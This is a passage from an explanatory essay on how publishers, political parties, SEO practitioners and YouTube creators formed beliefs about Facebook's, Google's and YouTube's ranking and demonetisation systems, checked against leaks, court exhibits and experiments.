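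Parties with opposite interests gave similar accounts of the ranking change, which makes those accounts more credible. The Washington Post interviewed Polish party staff in 2021, in a report that Stars and Stripes reprinted. Anna Sikora of the left-wing Razem party, which had not met Facebook's team, said that without "blood" a post would probably reach only the party's own bubble. Tomasz Grabarczyk of the far-right Confederation called the ranking a "hate algorithm" and was fairly content with it, since his party was good at emotional messages. Polskie Radio's *Facebook fomented online 'social-civil war' in Poland* (2021) cites a Facebook employee as saying that extremist parties in several countries celebrated the change. Parties that lost out have a motive to blame the algorithm, so it is more telling when parties that benefited credit it, since they would normally rather credit their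 own talent. However, the leaks were in the news by 2021, so these later interviews add less than the 2019 report.

### From complaints to experiments

Facebook's data scientists took the complaints seriously but did not treat them as proof. In November 2018 one of them checked Peretti's pattern and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. The same was true of links to 13 other popular publishers. This supported Peretti's view that divisive posts benefited publishers. It was weaker evidence about the ranking, since people may be more likely to click on a link when others are arguing in the comments.

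The parties' complaints pointed to reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. He cited political operatives and publishers who had said they relied more on negativity because the algorithm favoured reshares. Staff later focused on downstream MSI. In early tests, reducing it for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

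The integrity team, which worked on content quality, wanted to extend the change to other kinds of content. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed this to Mark Zuckerberg. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing it but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Staff kept experimenting in countries at risk of violence. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan, compared three measures over a month: slowing posts that were moving quickly along a reshare chain, demoting posts two or more reshares deep, and removing the downstream prediction for all content. The plan covered all content because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in those countries. Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and one employee said this had reduced inflammatory content there.

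These experiments are better evidence than the complaints, but the complaints helped staff decide where to look. The people who complained had no access to the ranking code, yet they correctly identified reshares as an input that mattered.

### The weight of an angry face

From 2017 Facebook also counted anger directly, weighting an "angry" reaction as five likes, the same as "love" and every other emoji reaction. According to a news report carried by Canal Meio, an employee asked before the 2018 launch whether this would favour controversy. The employee wrote that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would attract angry faces and perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues replied that it was possible. The employee had reached much the same conclusion as Peretti nearly a year before him, by reasoning from the weights to their likely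 effects.

In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of each reaction to that of four likes. In 2019 its researchers found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts, and some staff proposed counting them for less. The company held back because it did not want to rank one emotion above another. In 2020 it lowered the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes, and by 1 October the angry reaction had a weight of zero. Staff had also considered 0.5 and asked the communications department which figure would be more "externally defendable". Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

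Even when angry reactions carried their highest weight, Facebook as a whole did not reward anger much. An internal document from 2020 listed 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions a week. At five points each, the loves would be worth 55 billion points and the angry reactions about 2 billion. But anger was concentrated in politics. *One year in* (Nieman Lab, 2019) reported data from the tracking company NewsWhip in which angry was the top reaction to political content, though not to most other kinds. A party's social media manager sees mostly political posts, so she could be right that Facebook rewards anger in those posts but quite wrong about the rest of the site.

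The complaints contain no estimates of any weight, and there is some evidence that the parties would have estimated them badly. The Confederation had benefited from outrage, yet a year after Facebook cut the weight on angry reactions to zero, the party had not noticed much difference. That is understandable if furious comments were still earning up to 30 points each. Facebook had in effect been running a mixed ranker, and the cut removed most of the direct reward for outrage.

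### Whether negative posts really spread further

Dominik Batorski, a founder of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, checked the parties' account for the Washington Post. His firm analyzed public data on posts and found that a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before 2018, but that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared afterward. This supports the belief that negativity had started to work better.

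It gives much less support to the claim that the algorithm made the parties negative. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, appeared to turn negative in 2015, when it lost elections and before anyone had heard of MSI. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. The party that reported moving to 80% may have been a smaller one, and Batorski looked only at official pages, while much of the parties' fighting happened elsewhere. For example, Law and Justice's campaign rhetoric against LGBT "ideology" did not appear on its main account. Still, Poland's two largest parties do not fit the account that Facebook's researchers heard, and a party that has turned negative has an obvious reason to blame the algorithm.

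Shares are also an imperfect measure of ranking. Negative posts could have gained shares because Facebook showed them to more people, or because Poles had become angrier and shared more of what they saw. A Facebook spokeswoman correctly objected that engagement does not measure how many people see a post, but the figures that do are not public. An experiment that randomly assigned people to different rankings could separate the two explanations. Researchers later ran this kind of experiment on Twitter.

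Outside studies have tried to get around the problem by using comparison groups. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes one by Kevin Reuning and colleagues, who compared the Facebook pages of local Republican and Democratic parties in the United States. They concluded that the change may have doubled the Republicans' total shares relative to the Democrats' in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more. There was no similar jump on Twitter, so a general shift in political mood is a less likely explanation. Reuning said that nobody could establish the cause without access to the algorithm. Meta, Facebook's owner, dismissed the finding as "implausible" and pointed to a divisive election cycle.

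*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz, Batorski and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison, between 5.2 million posts from 40 American news organisations and posts from 21 non-news pages, such as Walmart and the NFL. A statistical search for breaks in the data found one around March 2018, about two months after the MSI announcement. Average reactions to a news post fell by roughly a fifth, from about 1,960 before the break to 1,550 after it. Measured against the non-news pages, however, only two later drops were statistically significant, and both came close to further cuts to news that Meta made in 2022 and 2023. Reactions to news fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose. Reactions to news recovered when Meta ended the policy in early 2025.

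Publishers who complained in 2018 of losing reach were probably right, and Facebook had told them to expect it, but their losses were small compared with later ones. The study measures visibility by reactions and does not test whether divisive news lost less than other news. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It found that the 2018 change had an immediate, large and lasting effect on the share of political posts in people's feeds, and suggests that political content held up because controversy gets people talking. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) leaves open how far the new weights explain changes in engagement with news.

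*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that in six countries, including Poland, negative posts from news outlets attracted fewer reactions and comments than other posts, especially if they were about politics, and were shared about equally often. This appears to contradict the parties, but the results varied so much between outlets that the effect sometimes went the other way, and parties' posts may perform differently from those of news outlets. Negative posts are also not the same as divisive ones. A report of a flood is negative but unlikely to divide readers, while Peretti's list about white people, which drew 16,000 comments, was presumably meant to be funny. The study therefore weakens the parties' claim about negativity more than Peretti's claim about divisiveness.

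### What the company was after

Peretti wrote that the new ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions". He believed what Facebook said about its objective but thought the ranking served it badly. The documents suggest he was right about the ranking but knew only part of the objective.

Zuckerberg said publicly that the change was for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. According to internal memos, the company was also worried that engagement was falling and that users might eventually leave. Both aims influenced the weights. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post with more feedback. A comment's 30 points may therefore partly reflect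 how well comments keep people posting.

Facebook's response when the two aims conflicted is more informative. In April 2018 staff found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and they proposed making up the loss by relying on it less and recommending more video. By the end of September the company had a mix of MSI and video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions". People do not usually call their ultimate goal a tactic, so for the ranking team, at least, MSI seems to have been largely a proxy for how often people used Facebook. A party in Warsaw could not have learnt this from its own posts, because comments would have raised their ranking whether MSI was the goal or a proxy.

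Peretti and the parties had claimed that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and gave them a reason to make more. Facebook's public reply mostly addressed a broader claim. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesman said. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a Facebook memo to staff, argued that polarisation in the United States began decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where many people use it. That may well be true. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came close to conceding the narrower claim when he said that people will find ways to exploit "any optimization".

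Zuckerberg also denied that Facebook deliberately pushed content that made people angry, arguing that advertisers do not want to appear next to it. The documents are consistent with his denial, but they support a different serious criticism, that Facebook learnt of a side effect and was slow to give up engagement to reduce it.

Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook used "healthy" as a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative and Trump videos. He had noticed political videos doing worse from the middle of 2017, and by his account Facebook told Republicans at a meeting in June 2018 that the changes were meant to counter misinformation. He may be right that the videos did worse, but the decline began about six months before the MSI change, which was partly aimed at passive video watching of every kind. Traffic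 to the right-wing site Breitbart fell by 46% in early 2018, compared with 12% for ABC News, but Topix, a site known for local community forums, lost 53%.

Most of the evidence on intent suggests that Facebook was not trying to hurt conservatives. A Washington Post report quoted by Election Law Blog, based on internal documents and more than a dozen current and former employees, found that Facebook had altered its feed algorithm to counter claims of bias against conservative publishers. If Reuning and colleagues are right, local Republican parties also gained from the 2018 change. Parscale had as much experience with Facebook as almost anyone in politics, and a large stake in how it worked, but an outsider can't tell from a fall in video views whether the company is targeting conservatives or just ranking video lower.

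## Search optimisers and Google's ranking signals

Facebook's documents made it possible to check what publishers and parties believed, but those beliefs are recorded mostly in second-hand complaints. The record is better for web search, because since 2005 people who try to get pages higher in Google's results have given numerical answers in surveys about what they think Google counts. Years later, an antitrust case and a leak revealed part of what Google does count.

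### A trade that runs on guesses

*Search engine optimisation*, or SEO, means changing a website so that search engines rank it higher. The café owner does a little of it when she puts "soup" in the title of her web page or persuades the local paper to link to her menu. Professionals do it for clients, and Utsav Gandhi, writing for ProMarket in 2024, put the size of the industry at $74 billion. Gandhi describes how search traffic to HouseFresh, a site that reviews air purifiers, fell from about 4,000 visitors a day in October 2023 to 200 a day in 2024, after a series of changes to Google's algorithm. Propagandists also use SEO. Bradshaw (2019), in *Disinformation optimised*, followed 29 junk news sites and concluded that SEO did more than paid advertising to get them found on Google.

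Search optimisers have left a fuller account of their beliefs than any other strategic users. Rand Fishkin began surveying them in 2005 at his company Moz and repeated the survey every two years until 2015. He ran it again in 2019 at his next company, SparkToro. Google's representatives also comment publicly on particular theories, so there is often an official position to compare with the belief.

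Practitioners can also run experiments, which the participants in the feed-ranking study could not. Fishkin recalled that for about twenty years they could get five or ten good sites to link to a page, using the words of a search as the link text, and watch the page rise in the results. Few folk models have been tested so regularly. But an experiment on a live website tests only how Google ranks pages at the time, and most beliefs about Google are harder to test than the belief that such links raise a page's ranking.

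### What practitioners believed in 2019

For SparkToro's *Google Ranking Factors 2019* (2019), 1,584 practitioners rated 26 factors by how much weight they thought Google gave each one in its ordinary list of links. The scale ran from 0 (not used) through 5 (moderate weight) to 10 (very heavy weight). The relevance of a page's content had the highest average, 8.52. Nanji, in *The Top Google Search Rank Factors According to SEO Experts*, gives the next two averages, 7.87 for the quality of the sites that link to a page and 7.5 for words closely related to the search. The lowest average was 4.19, for having a keyword in the site's domain name.

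One of the 26 factors was data on which results searchers click, how long they stay and whether they "pogo-stick" (come straight back and try another result). It comes 13th in SparkToro's list, which appears to run from the highest score to the lowest. Page speed, in 12th place, averaged 6.8, and the amount of content on a page, in 17th, averaged 5.69 according to the marketing agency Napier, so the score for click and usage data would fall between those two. Practitioners as a group thought that Google used this data and gave it more than moderate weight, but slightly less than page speed.

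Respondents disagreed sharply about some factors, which these averages don't show. Fishkin described the ratings for keywords in the domain name as two towers, one of people who thought the keywords did nothing and one of people who thought they mattered a lot, so rather few people gave ratings near the average of 4.19. Most respondents would also have objected to giving each factor a single number. According to *Google Ranking Factors from the SEO Community*, 66.3% thought that the weights varied widely with the search.

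The survey offers only weak evidence on whether experience makes folk models more accurate, because respondents rated their own expertise. SparkToro compared everyone's answers with those of the 129 people who placed themselves in the top 10% of the field. These self-described experts generally gave slightly lower scores. The largest differences were 1.06 points for keywords in a page's address and 0.97 for the age of the site. Fishkin thought both factors were overrated, so the experts differed in the direction he would have expected. Beginners may also have learned the trade from the experts' blogs, in which case the similarity of their answers would mostly reflect what they had read.

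Practitioners did not always act in line with their ratings. *What Google Says vs. What SEOs Believe* (Enge and Fishkin, 2019), a webinar about the results, discussed the 6.8 for page speed, and Eric Enge asked why people who thought speed so important did so little about it. In the earlier model of effort and payoff, people make little effort when they believe the payoff is low or when the work is demanding. Making a large site faster can take months of engineers' time, so neglecting speed doesn't prove that practitioners rated it insincerely. Fishkin, who had seen plenty of slow sites do well, had given speed a 2 or a 3.

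### What the court case and the leak disclosed

In 2020 the US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google for monopolising web search. They won in 2024, and the court then had to decide how to restore competition. The plaintiffs wanted Google to share data with its rivals, so the two sides argued in detail about what goes into a ranking and how much of it comes from users.

Early in 2025, Google's lawyers and its expert witness spoke to two of the engineers who had built the ranking system, and notes of both calls became exhibits. The first, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), lists three fundamental signals, which are numbers that Google computes about a page. They are anchors (links from other pages), body (the words on the page) and clicks (how long users stayed on the page before going back to the results). Google combines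 at least these three into a score for how well a page fits a search.

Kim also described Q*, a page-quality score for how trustworthy a page is. It depends largely on the site rather than on the search. One of its inputs is PageRank, Google's original method of scoring a page by the links to it from other pages. Kim mentioned a popularity signal that uses data from Chrome, Google's browser.

Pandu Nayak, the other engineer, said that Google used more than 100 raw signals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes one of them, *Navboost*, as a measure of how often users click on a particular page for a particular search. Google keeps separate counts for different locations and types of device, and uses the most recent 13 months of clicks. Suppose that people in the café owner's town search for "lunch soup" on their phones, and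 over 13 months 300 of them click on her page and 40 on the baker's. Navboost would hold both counts, and they would favour her page the next time somebody nearby made the same search. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) recounts that an engineer who testified at the trial called Navboost a "memorization system" and "just a giant table".

The notes come from Google's side of a lawsuit, and some of their contents suited its case. Google was arguing that rivals could copy its work if they got its data, and Kim repeatedly remarked how easy that would be. His account of clicks is more credible because it went against Google's interests. The court had already found that Google's exclusive deals with browser developers and phone makers shut out its rivals and so gave it far more user data than they had. Kim, a senior engineer, called clicks fundamental,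 which suggested that this extra data mattered.

The May 2024 leak consisted of internal documentation for about 2,500 modules, with more than 14,000 *attributes*, which are named pieces of information that Google can store about a page, a site or a search. Google confirmed that the documents were real but said that some might be outdated or incomplete. Gandhi compares them to a list of ingredients without the recipe. That comparison may overstate what they reveal, because an attribute's name shows only that Google stores a piece of information, or once planned to, and the ranking may never use it.

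Gandhi asks why Google would collect data on a site's age if it didn't use it. Google may well use the data, but ranking is only one possible use. The court found, for example, that Google's quality and popularity signals also help it decide how often to check a page for changes.

### The beliefs beside the documents

The table compares eight of the 2019 beliefs with this evidence. A score is a range where SparkToro's list places the factor between two known scores. The verdict covers only whether Google counts the factor at all.

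| Google counts... | Score in 2019 | Google's public position | Documentary evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links from good sites | 7.87 | Acknowledged | Anchors are a fundamental signal; PageRank feeds into quality | Right |
| Authority of the whole site | 6.8–7.5 | Denied having "anything like" a score for it | Q* depends largely on the site | Right |
| Mobile-friendliness | 6.8–7.5 | Acknowledged | Nayak confirmed that Google promised to rank such sites higher on phones | Right |
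| Page speed | 6.8 | A minor factor | Google gave developers a tool for it; no signal named | Undecidable |
| Clicks and usage | 5.69–6.8 | Denied | Clicks are a fundamental signal; Navboost | Right |
| Freshness | 5.69–6.8 | Denied favouring it | On an internal list of aspects of search quality | Probably right |
| Amount of content | 5.69 | No minimum length | Words on the page count; nothing on length | Undecidable |
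| Age of the site | 4.7–5.2 | Not specifically a factor | An attribute called "hostAge" | Undecidable |

The evidence refutes none of the eight beliefs. That is partly to the practitioners' credit, but this kind of evidence can confirm a belief much more easily than it can refute one. An engineer who names a signal confirms that it exists, but leaving one out doesn't rule it out, because he may have run out of time or a lawyer may have redacted the line. A match in the leak is also weak evidence, because a determined reader can find a name among its 14,000 attributes to fit almost any theory.

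Some of the practitioners' correct beliefs are also better evidence of skill than others. Google had made PageRank famous and had told developers that it would favour mobile-friendly sites, so practitioners who believed in these signals were repeating the company, like the publishers who had learned about shares from Facebook's webinar. Their beliefs about clicks and site-wide authority are much better evidence, because Google had denied both and the exhibits support the practitioners.

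Even after the leak, the belief that Google favours old sites can be neither confirmed nor refuted. O'Reilly's *Analyzing Ranking Factors* summarises an early survey in Fishkin's series, in which the top nine factors included age but not clicks. By 2019 age had fallen to 23rd of 26. According to Zyppy's *Influential Google Ranking Factors for SEO*, Google's position was that a domain's age was not specifically a factor, but that it might look at when it first visited a site. The leaked "hostAge" fits both that statement and the theory that Google favours old sites. It also doesn't refute Fishkin's view that old sites tend to rank higher but that Google doesn't use age to rank them. Google could, for instance, use age only to hold back new spam sites, in which case a bakery wouldn't rank higher for having been online for twenty years.

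The belief that more content helps a page rank may even be backwards. Nayak said that Google's traditional approach to ranking was in the style of BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by how often the words of the search appear on it. BM25 counts length against a page. With the usual settings, and before an adjustment for how rare a word is, a word that appears three times earns 1.57 points on a page of average length and 0.96 on a page four times as long. A longer page also contains more words that might match a search, so it often does well anyway. Practitioners were right that long pages often appear near the top of the results, but Fishkin thought they had mistaken this correlation for a cause.

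### Why the weights remain unknown

SparkToro asked practitioners how much weight Google's ranking signals carry, but the leaked documents contain almost nothing to check their answers against. According to the notes of his call, Kim pointed out that the documents lack the "curves and thresholds" that turn a raw number into a score.

The curves also mean that a factor has no single weight. Nayak explained that Google's main signals add up the logarithms of raw signals. A logarithm grows by the same amount each time a number gets ten times larger. If links were scored by their base-10 logarithm, a site that went from 10 links to 100 would gain one point, while a site with 1,000 links that added the same 90 would gain about 0.04. Both owners would be describing their own experience accurately when the first reported that links are enormously important and the second that they hardly matter.

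Kim said that engineers often take a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and decide where its threshold should be. Suppose, for example, that a page loses up to one point for slowness, and that the loss for a load time of *t* seconds is 1/(1 + e^(8−*t*)), a curve centred on eight seconds. Cutting the time from ten seconds to eight recovers 0.38 points, while cutting it from three seconds to two recovers only 0.004. Enge believed that speed worked roughly like this and mattered only for extremely slow pages. A practitioner with a fairly fast site could therefore run careful experiments for years and correctly find no benefit from making it faster.

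It is therefore hard to say whether practitioners were wrong to rank clicks 13th. They ranked the text of links to a page 15th, its first time outside the top ten in the surveys' history, and Fishkin thought that was probably a mistake. Kim called both signals fundamental, so practitioners may well have underrated them, though a fundamental signal need not carry much weight. Kim also said that the score combining them was in constant development until about five years before the call, so the mix in 2019 may have been different.

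### What Google said about clicks

By 2019 Google had been dismissing theories about clicks for years. Search Engine Roundtable's *SEMrush SEO Ranking Factors 2017 Report Cites Factors Google Denies* (2017) lists traffic, bounce rates (the share of visits that end after one page) and time on site among the things Google said it didn't use. In another statement, Google called both dwell time (how long a searcher spends on a page) and the rate at which people click on a result "generally made up crap". Kim's definition of the click signal roughly matches dwell time.

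*Ranking for Research*, an internal Google slide deck probably from late 2018, advises researchers to discuss the use of clicks only with people who need to know and who understand not to talk about it outside the company. It adds: "Google has a public position. It is debatable. But please don't craft your own."

The slides also give a legitimate reason for secrecy. Attempts to manipulate the results were constant, sophisticated and well funded, and Google expected SEOs to use anything it revealed. Clicks are especially easy to fake. If Google had confirmed that it counted clicks, the café owner's less scrupulous competitors could have paid people to click on their menus.

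Google's denial that it uses a signal is weak evidence because Google has a motive to deny it either way. Suppose an investigator thinks it 50% likely that Google counts clicks. She assumes that Google would certainly deny counting them if it didn't, and would deny it with 90% probability if it did. The denial then multiplies the odds by 0.9, which lowers her estimate only to about 47%. It would be stronger evidence if Google had nothing to lose by admitting that it counts clicks. Social media companies' denials that they secretly hide users' posts raise the same problem.

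Some official answers were true in a narrow sense. Enge recalled an audience member asking Matt Cutts, then a well-known Google spokesman, whether Google used bounce rate. Cutts ended a long answer by saying that Google did not use the bounce rate from Google Analytics, its tool for measuring website visits. Enge remarked, "That wasn't the question." Google could have measured the same behaviour from its own results page.

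Practitioners seem to have recognised which denials to doubt. SparkToro's *Marketers Say Most of Google's Public Statements Are False or Misleading* (2019) reports how they rated 20 official statements from 0 ("provably false") to 4 (wholly transparent). The average was 1.97. The statement that Google had nothing like a website authority score got the lowest rating, 1.1, and Napier reports that 36% called it provably false. The dismissal of clicks and dwell time got 1.4. The exhibits contradict both statements. They don't cover the other statement in the bottom three, that sites built with the website-builder Wix work fine in search.

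General cynicism could have produced some of this success, since people who disbelieve everything will catch every false denial. Search Engine Roundtable's *Only 10% Of SEOs Trust Google (Same As 10 Years Ago)* (2024) reported a poll taken after the leak, in which only a tenth of more than 1,700 people said they would trust Google from then on. In 2014, the same share had said that Google did not lie. But the 2019 ratings varied a good deal, and practitioners gave 3.2 to the statement that there is no minimum length for a page, far more than cynics would have given it. Their doubts about specific denials were arguably a better guide to Google's signals than their estimates of weight.

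Google's denials may still have misled some practitioners and kept the score for clicks down. A practitioner who half believed Google might have rated clicks 5 instead of 8, then spent the client's money on page speed. The survey can't show whether this happened, because SparkToro published averages and not the reasoning behind them.

### Clicks as an input and as an objective

According to the notes of his call, Nayak said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a good experience. A practitioner who knows that Google counts clicks might conclude that it wants people to click, but Nayak's account gives little support for this.

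He gave an example of how clicks can mislead. An early signal compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked on it. But people tend to click on whatever is at the top. For a search such as "currency conversion", the first result might be good but no better than the second, and it would still get more clicks. If Google had rewarded it for those clicks, its position would have kept it at the top. An engineer changed the signal to account for a link's position.

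Outsiders face the same problem but cannot correct for it. In 2017 the software company SEMrush examined the top 100 results for 600,000 keywords and declared direct visits to a website the most important ranking factor. Popular sites get many visits and also rank well, so visits and rankings would be correlated even if Google ignored visits. SEMrush may still have been partly right, since Kim described a popularity signal that uses Chrome data. The District Court noted exhibits that pointed to data on Chrome visits, but it had no testimony on how much the data contributed and declined to go further.

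The exhibits contain some evidence of what Google was trying to achieve. In its slides, Google lists 18 aspects of search quality, including relevance, freshness, privacy and "social fairness", and says it is tough to capture everything in a metric. It also calls the link between user behaviour and result quality "tenuous". Google measured quality partly with scores from human raters, and it trained one of its ranking models, RankEmbed, on those scores and search logs. A good rating from a human rater is therefore closer to Google's objective than a click is.

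SparkToro didn't ask about objectives, but Fishkin said in the webinar that he suspected Google designed its results page to answer questions on the spot, so that people wouldn't need to click on a website. He didn't want to call this a conspiracy theory. The exhibits can't settle whether he was right, because almost everything practitioners learned from the case concerns the blue links, and Kim said that these and the other features on the page each have their own ranking. Google also earns most of its money from search advertising, and an engineer's description of a ranking signal would not show how much that influences the page's layout.

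### The 2026 survey

According to *131 SEO Experts Just Ranked Google's Ranking Factors. Backlinks Did Not Die* (Hartzer, 2026), Cyrus and Dawn Shepard published a successor to Fishkin's surveys on 9 September 2026. Zyppy (2026) asked 131 specialists to rate more than 100 factors from −3 to +3 and then name the three most important in their own words. Relevance came first, named by 57.1%, followed by links from other sites (54.8%) and content quality (47.6%). Click signals came fifth, named by 29.4%, and 19.8% named user satisfaction, which overlaps with clicks.

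The two surveys are too different to show that specialists have become more accurate since 2019, when clicks ranked 13th. Fishkin's was open to anyone who followed a link, while the Shepards approached a little over 200 respected specialists. Fishkin also asked for a rating of each factor, and a factor that everyone rates at 6 out of 10 might not make anyone's top three.

Even a perfect comparison would mostly measure how many people had followed the news. Zyppy attributes the rise of user signals to the evidence from the trial and the leak. One respondent wrote that "Navboost is still a monster", using Google's internal name for the signal. Cyrus Shepard, in *On-Page Features That Correlate With Big Google Updates*, says he learned about click signals from the leak, the trial and Google's patents. He mentions two, "goodClicks" and "lastLongClicks", by names that nobody could have worked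 out from watching a website's traffic.

These beliefs are probably correct, but they are no longer independent evidence. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Google counts clicks, and that the exhibits' contents are 50 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The exhibits raise her odds from 0.25 to 12.5, which is a probability of about 93%. If forty specialists who have read the same exhibits then tell her that clicks count, her estimate should stay at 93%. In 2019 each specialist's opinion might have added some evidence. Now they are repeating a shared source, as the nine followers repeated one user's post, although here the source is a Google engineer.

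Disclosure can also spread mistakes. If a well-known analyst misreads an attribute such as "hostAge", hundreds of practitioners may adopt the error at once and hold it more confidently because it seems to come from Google. The belief that Navboost is a monster is a milder case. The exhibits show that Navboost exists and what it counts, but not that it outweighs other signals. The respondent may have learned its strength from years of client work or inferred it from the excitement over the disclosures.

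Other beliefs in the 2026 survey remain useful because the documents don't cover them. Specialists still disagree about page speed. One called it the most overrated thing in SEO and thought a page either loads in time or doesn't, which is how a steep sigmoid would look from outside. Another said speed matters a great deal for a huge online shop but not for a local car dealer. A third specialist was surprised that a site with the exact search words in its domain name could still rank for a competitive term with a fraction of the usual effort. They seem to be describing their own results, so an investigator could learn from each.

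Such surveys should ask respondents when they formed each belief and what persuaded them. Neither the 2019 survey nor, apparently, the 2026 one did this for each factor. But the 2019 ratings predate the leak and the trial, which makes them better evidence about clicks than anything a specialist can say today.

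## YouTube and TikTok creators and hidden penalties

Search specialists eventually got court exhibits to compare with their beliefs, but YouTube and TikTok creators have had fewer documents to check theirs against. Many of these creators' beliefs are about penalties. When a video reaches a tenth of the creator's usual audience, or suddenly stops earning money, the creator wants to know whether the platform has penalised it, and why. This is hard to tell because bad luck or bored viewers can have the same effect as a penalty. In one case, though, creators ran thousands of small experiments on the system that decided their pay.

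### Dashboards, gossip and experts

A creator's only first-hand information is her own view counts, watch time and income. But these come from one channel. If her views rise after she changes her thumbnails in the week that schools break up for summer, she can't tell whether the thumbnails or the holiday caused the increase.

For *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, Bishop (2019) followed British beauty vloggers for three years and interviewed ten of them. She calls the theories they shared about the platform "algorithmic gossip" and argues that researchers should take it seriously as a source of information. Gossip is most useful when people pool their observations and find patterns that none of them could see alone. If twenty vloggers with different audiences all lose a third of their views on the same Tuesday, a change at YouTube is a better explanation than twenty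 unrelated mistakes. The Internet Creators Guild, a membership organisation, collected such observations in a "Platform Changelog". But membership cost $75 to $500 a year, and a lifestyle vlogger called Lucy told Bishop that she couldn't afford it when the guild started.

Informal gossip is less balanced. Amy, a part-time vlogger, got most of her information from "disgruntled friends and acquaintances", particularly when the algorithm seemed to be going wrong. Suppose that 200 vloggers mention acne in a video, and each has a one in ten chance of a bad month. About 20 of them will have a bad month through luck alone, and if they compare notes, they will find that they all mentioned acne beforehand. The other 180 have nothing to complain about, so nobody hears from them. The 20 did not copy each other, unlike the nine followers who repeated one user's post, but their agreement is still no evidence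 that YouTube penalizes videos that mention acne.

Some people sell their theories about the algorithm. Bishop (2020), in *Algorithmic experts*, studied two American consultants: Matthew Patrick, whose channel The Game Theorists had 11 million subscribers, and Matt Gielen, who became known in 2016 for an article on reverse-engineering YouTube's algorithm. In her view they offer "algorithmic lore", a mixture of data, theory and assumptions presented as a story about how the algorithm works. A consultant with several clients can compare more channels than a vlogger can, so his advice may contain real information. But he also has a commercial reason to sound certain, and when he is wrong he misleads far more people than a friend would.

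Experts like to tell the story of the Reply Girls, a group of women on YouTube who got millions of views in 2011 and 2012 by using pictures of their cleavage as thumbnails. YouTube's algorithm rewarded clicks at the time, and the company responded by giving more weight to how long people watched. As with Melon's muted plays, this response is good evidence that the tactic worked. It also suggests that clicks were only a proxy for what YouTube wanted.

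Acting on a belief about an algorithm can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Bishop discusses research by Kelley Cotter on Instagram influencers, who interacted heavily with followers, or used bots to simulate interaction, because they thought this would make them more visible. Cotter calls this "playing the visibility game". An influencer who answers many comments will probably get more comments back, and her posts may then reach more people. She will conclude that the algorithm rewards her replies, although it might count only the comments she receives.

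### Testing 15,000 titles

*Demonetisation* means removing some or all of the ads from a video, which reduces or ends the creator's income from it. In 2019 YouTube's software made the first decision and marked demonetised videos with a yellow dollar sign on the creator's dashboard. Creators could then appeal to a human reviewer.

Many LGBTQ creators believed that words such as "gay" or "transgender" were enough to trigger a penalty. The Verge's *YouTube moderation bots punish videos tagged as ‘gay’ or ‘lesbian,’ study finds* describes the YouTuber Petty Paige, who flashed a yellow dollar sign on screen to tell fans that a linked document explained her odd choice of words. Sending viewers to a separate document is a nuisance, so she presumably thought the penalty for using the plain words was large.

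Creators had some reason for suspicion. MEL Magazine recounts that YouTube apologised in 2017 after a filter wrongly hid LGBTQ videos, including one of a lesbian wedding. But the filter was Restricted Mode, an optional setting that screens out mature content and has nothing to do with advertising.

Creators' explanations for demonetisation also depended on the kind of videos they made. Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues, in *Give everybody [..] a little bit more equity*, interviewed 20 creators, nine of whom had made videos featuring a group such as LGBTQ or Black people. Eight of those nine thought YouTube had demonetised them because of the group. None of the other eleven gave this reason; they mostly mentioned things like copyright or violence. This pattern would appear if the software was biased, or if people blamed whatever was most distinctive about their videos.

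Creators could, however, test the belief by uploading a video as "unlisted", which kept it out of public view, and getting the software's decision within about two hours. In the summer of 2019 three people did this on a large scale: Andrew, who ran a channel called YouTube Analyzed; Een, of the commentary channel Nerd City; and Sealow, who ran a small research firm. Andrew spent about a month uploading harmless clips of one or two seconds, each titled with a different word from a list of roughly 15,300 that he had taken from dictionaries and Google results. Sealow then automated a second round of 14,000 words.

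About 900 words led to demonetisation. But Tubefilter's *Nerd City Calls On YouTube For More Demonetization Transparency Amid New Study* (2019) reports that the results in the spreadsheet were less consistent than the testers' video suggested. "Gay" failed consistently, while "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" and "queer" usually passed. "Abortion" failed, but "abortions" passed. At least one anti-gay slur also passed, while "Colorado" failed.

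Few people would title a video just "gay", so the three also ran a paired test with full titles. They took 100 titles from the top search results for "gay", "lesbian" and "LGBTQ", and YouTube demonetised 33 of them. When they replaced the LGBTQ words with "happy" or "friend", YouTube demonetised none of the 33.

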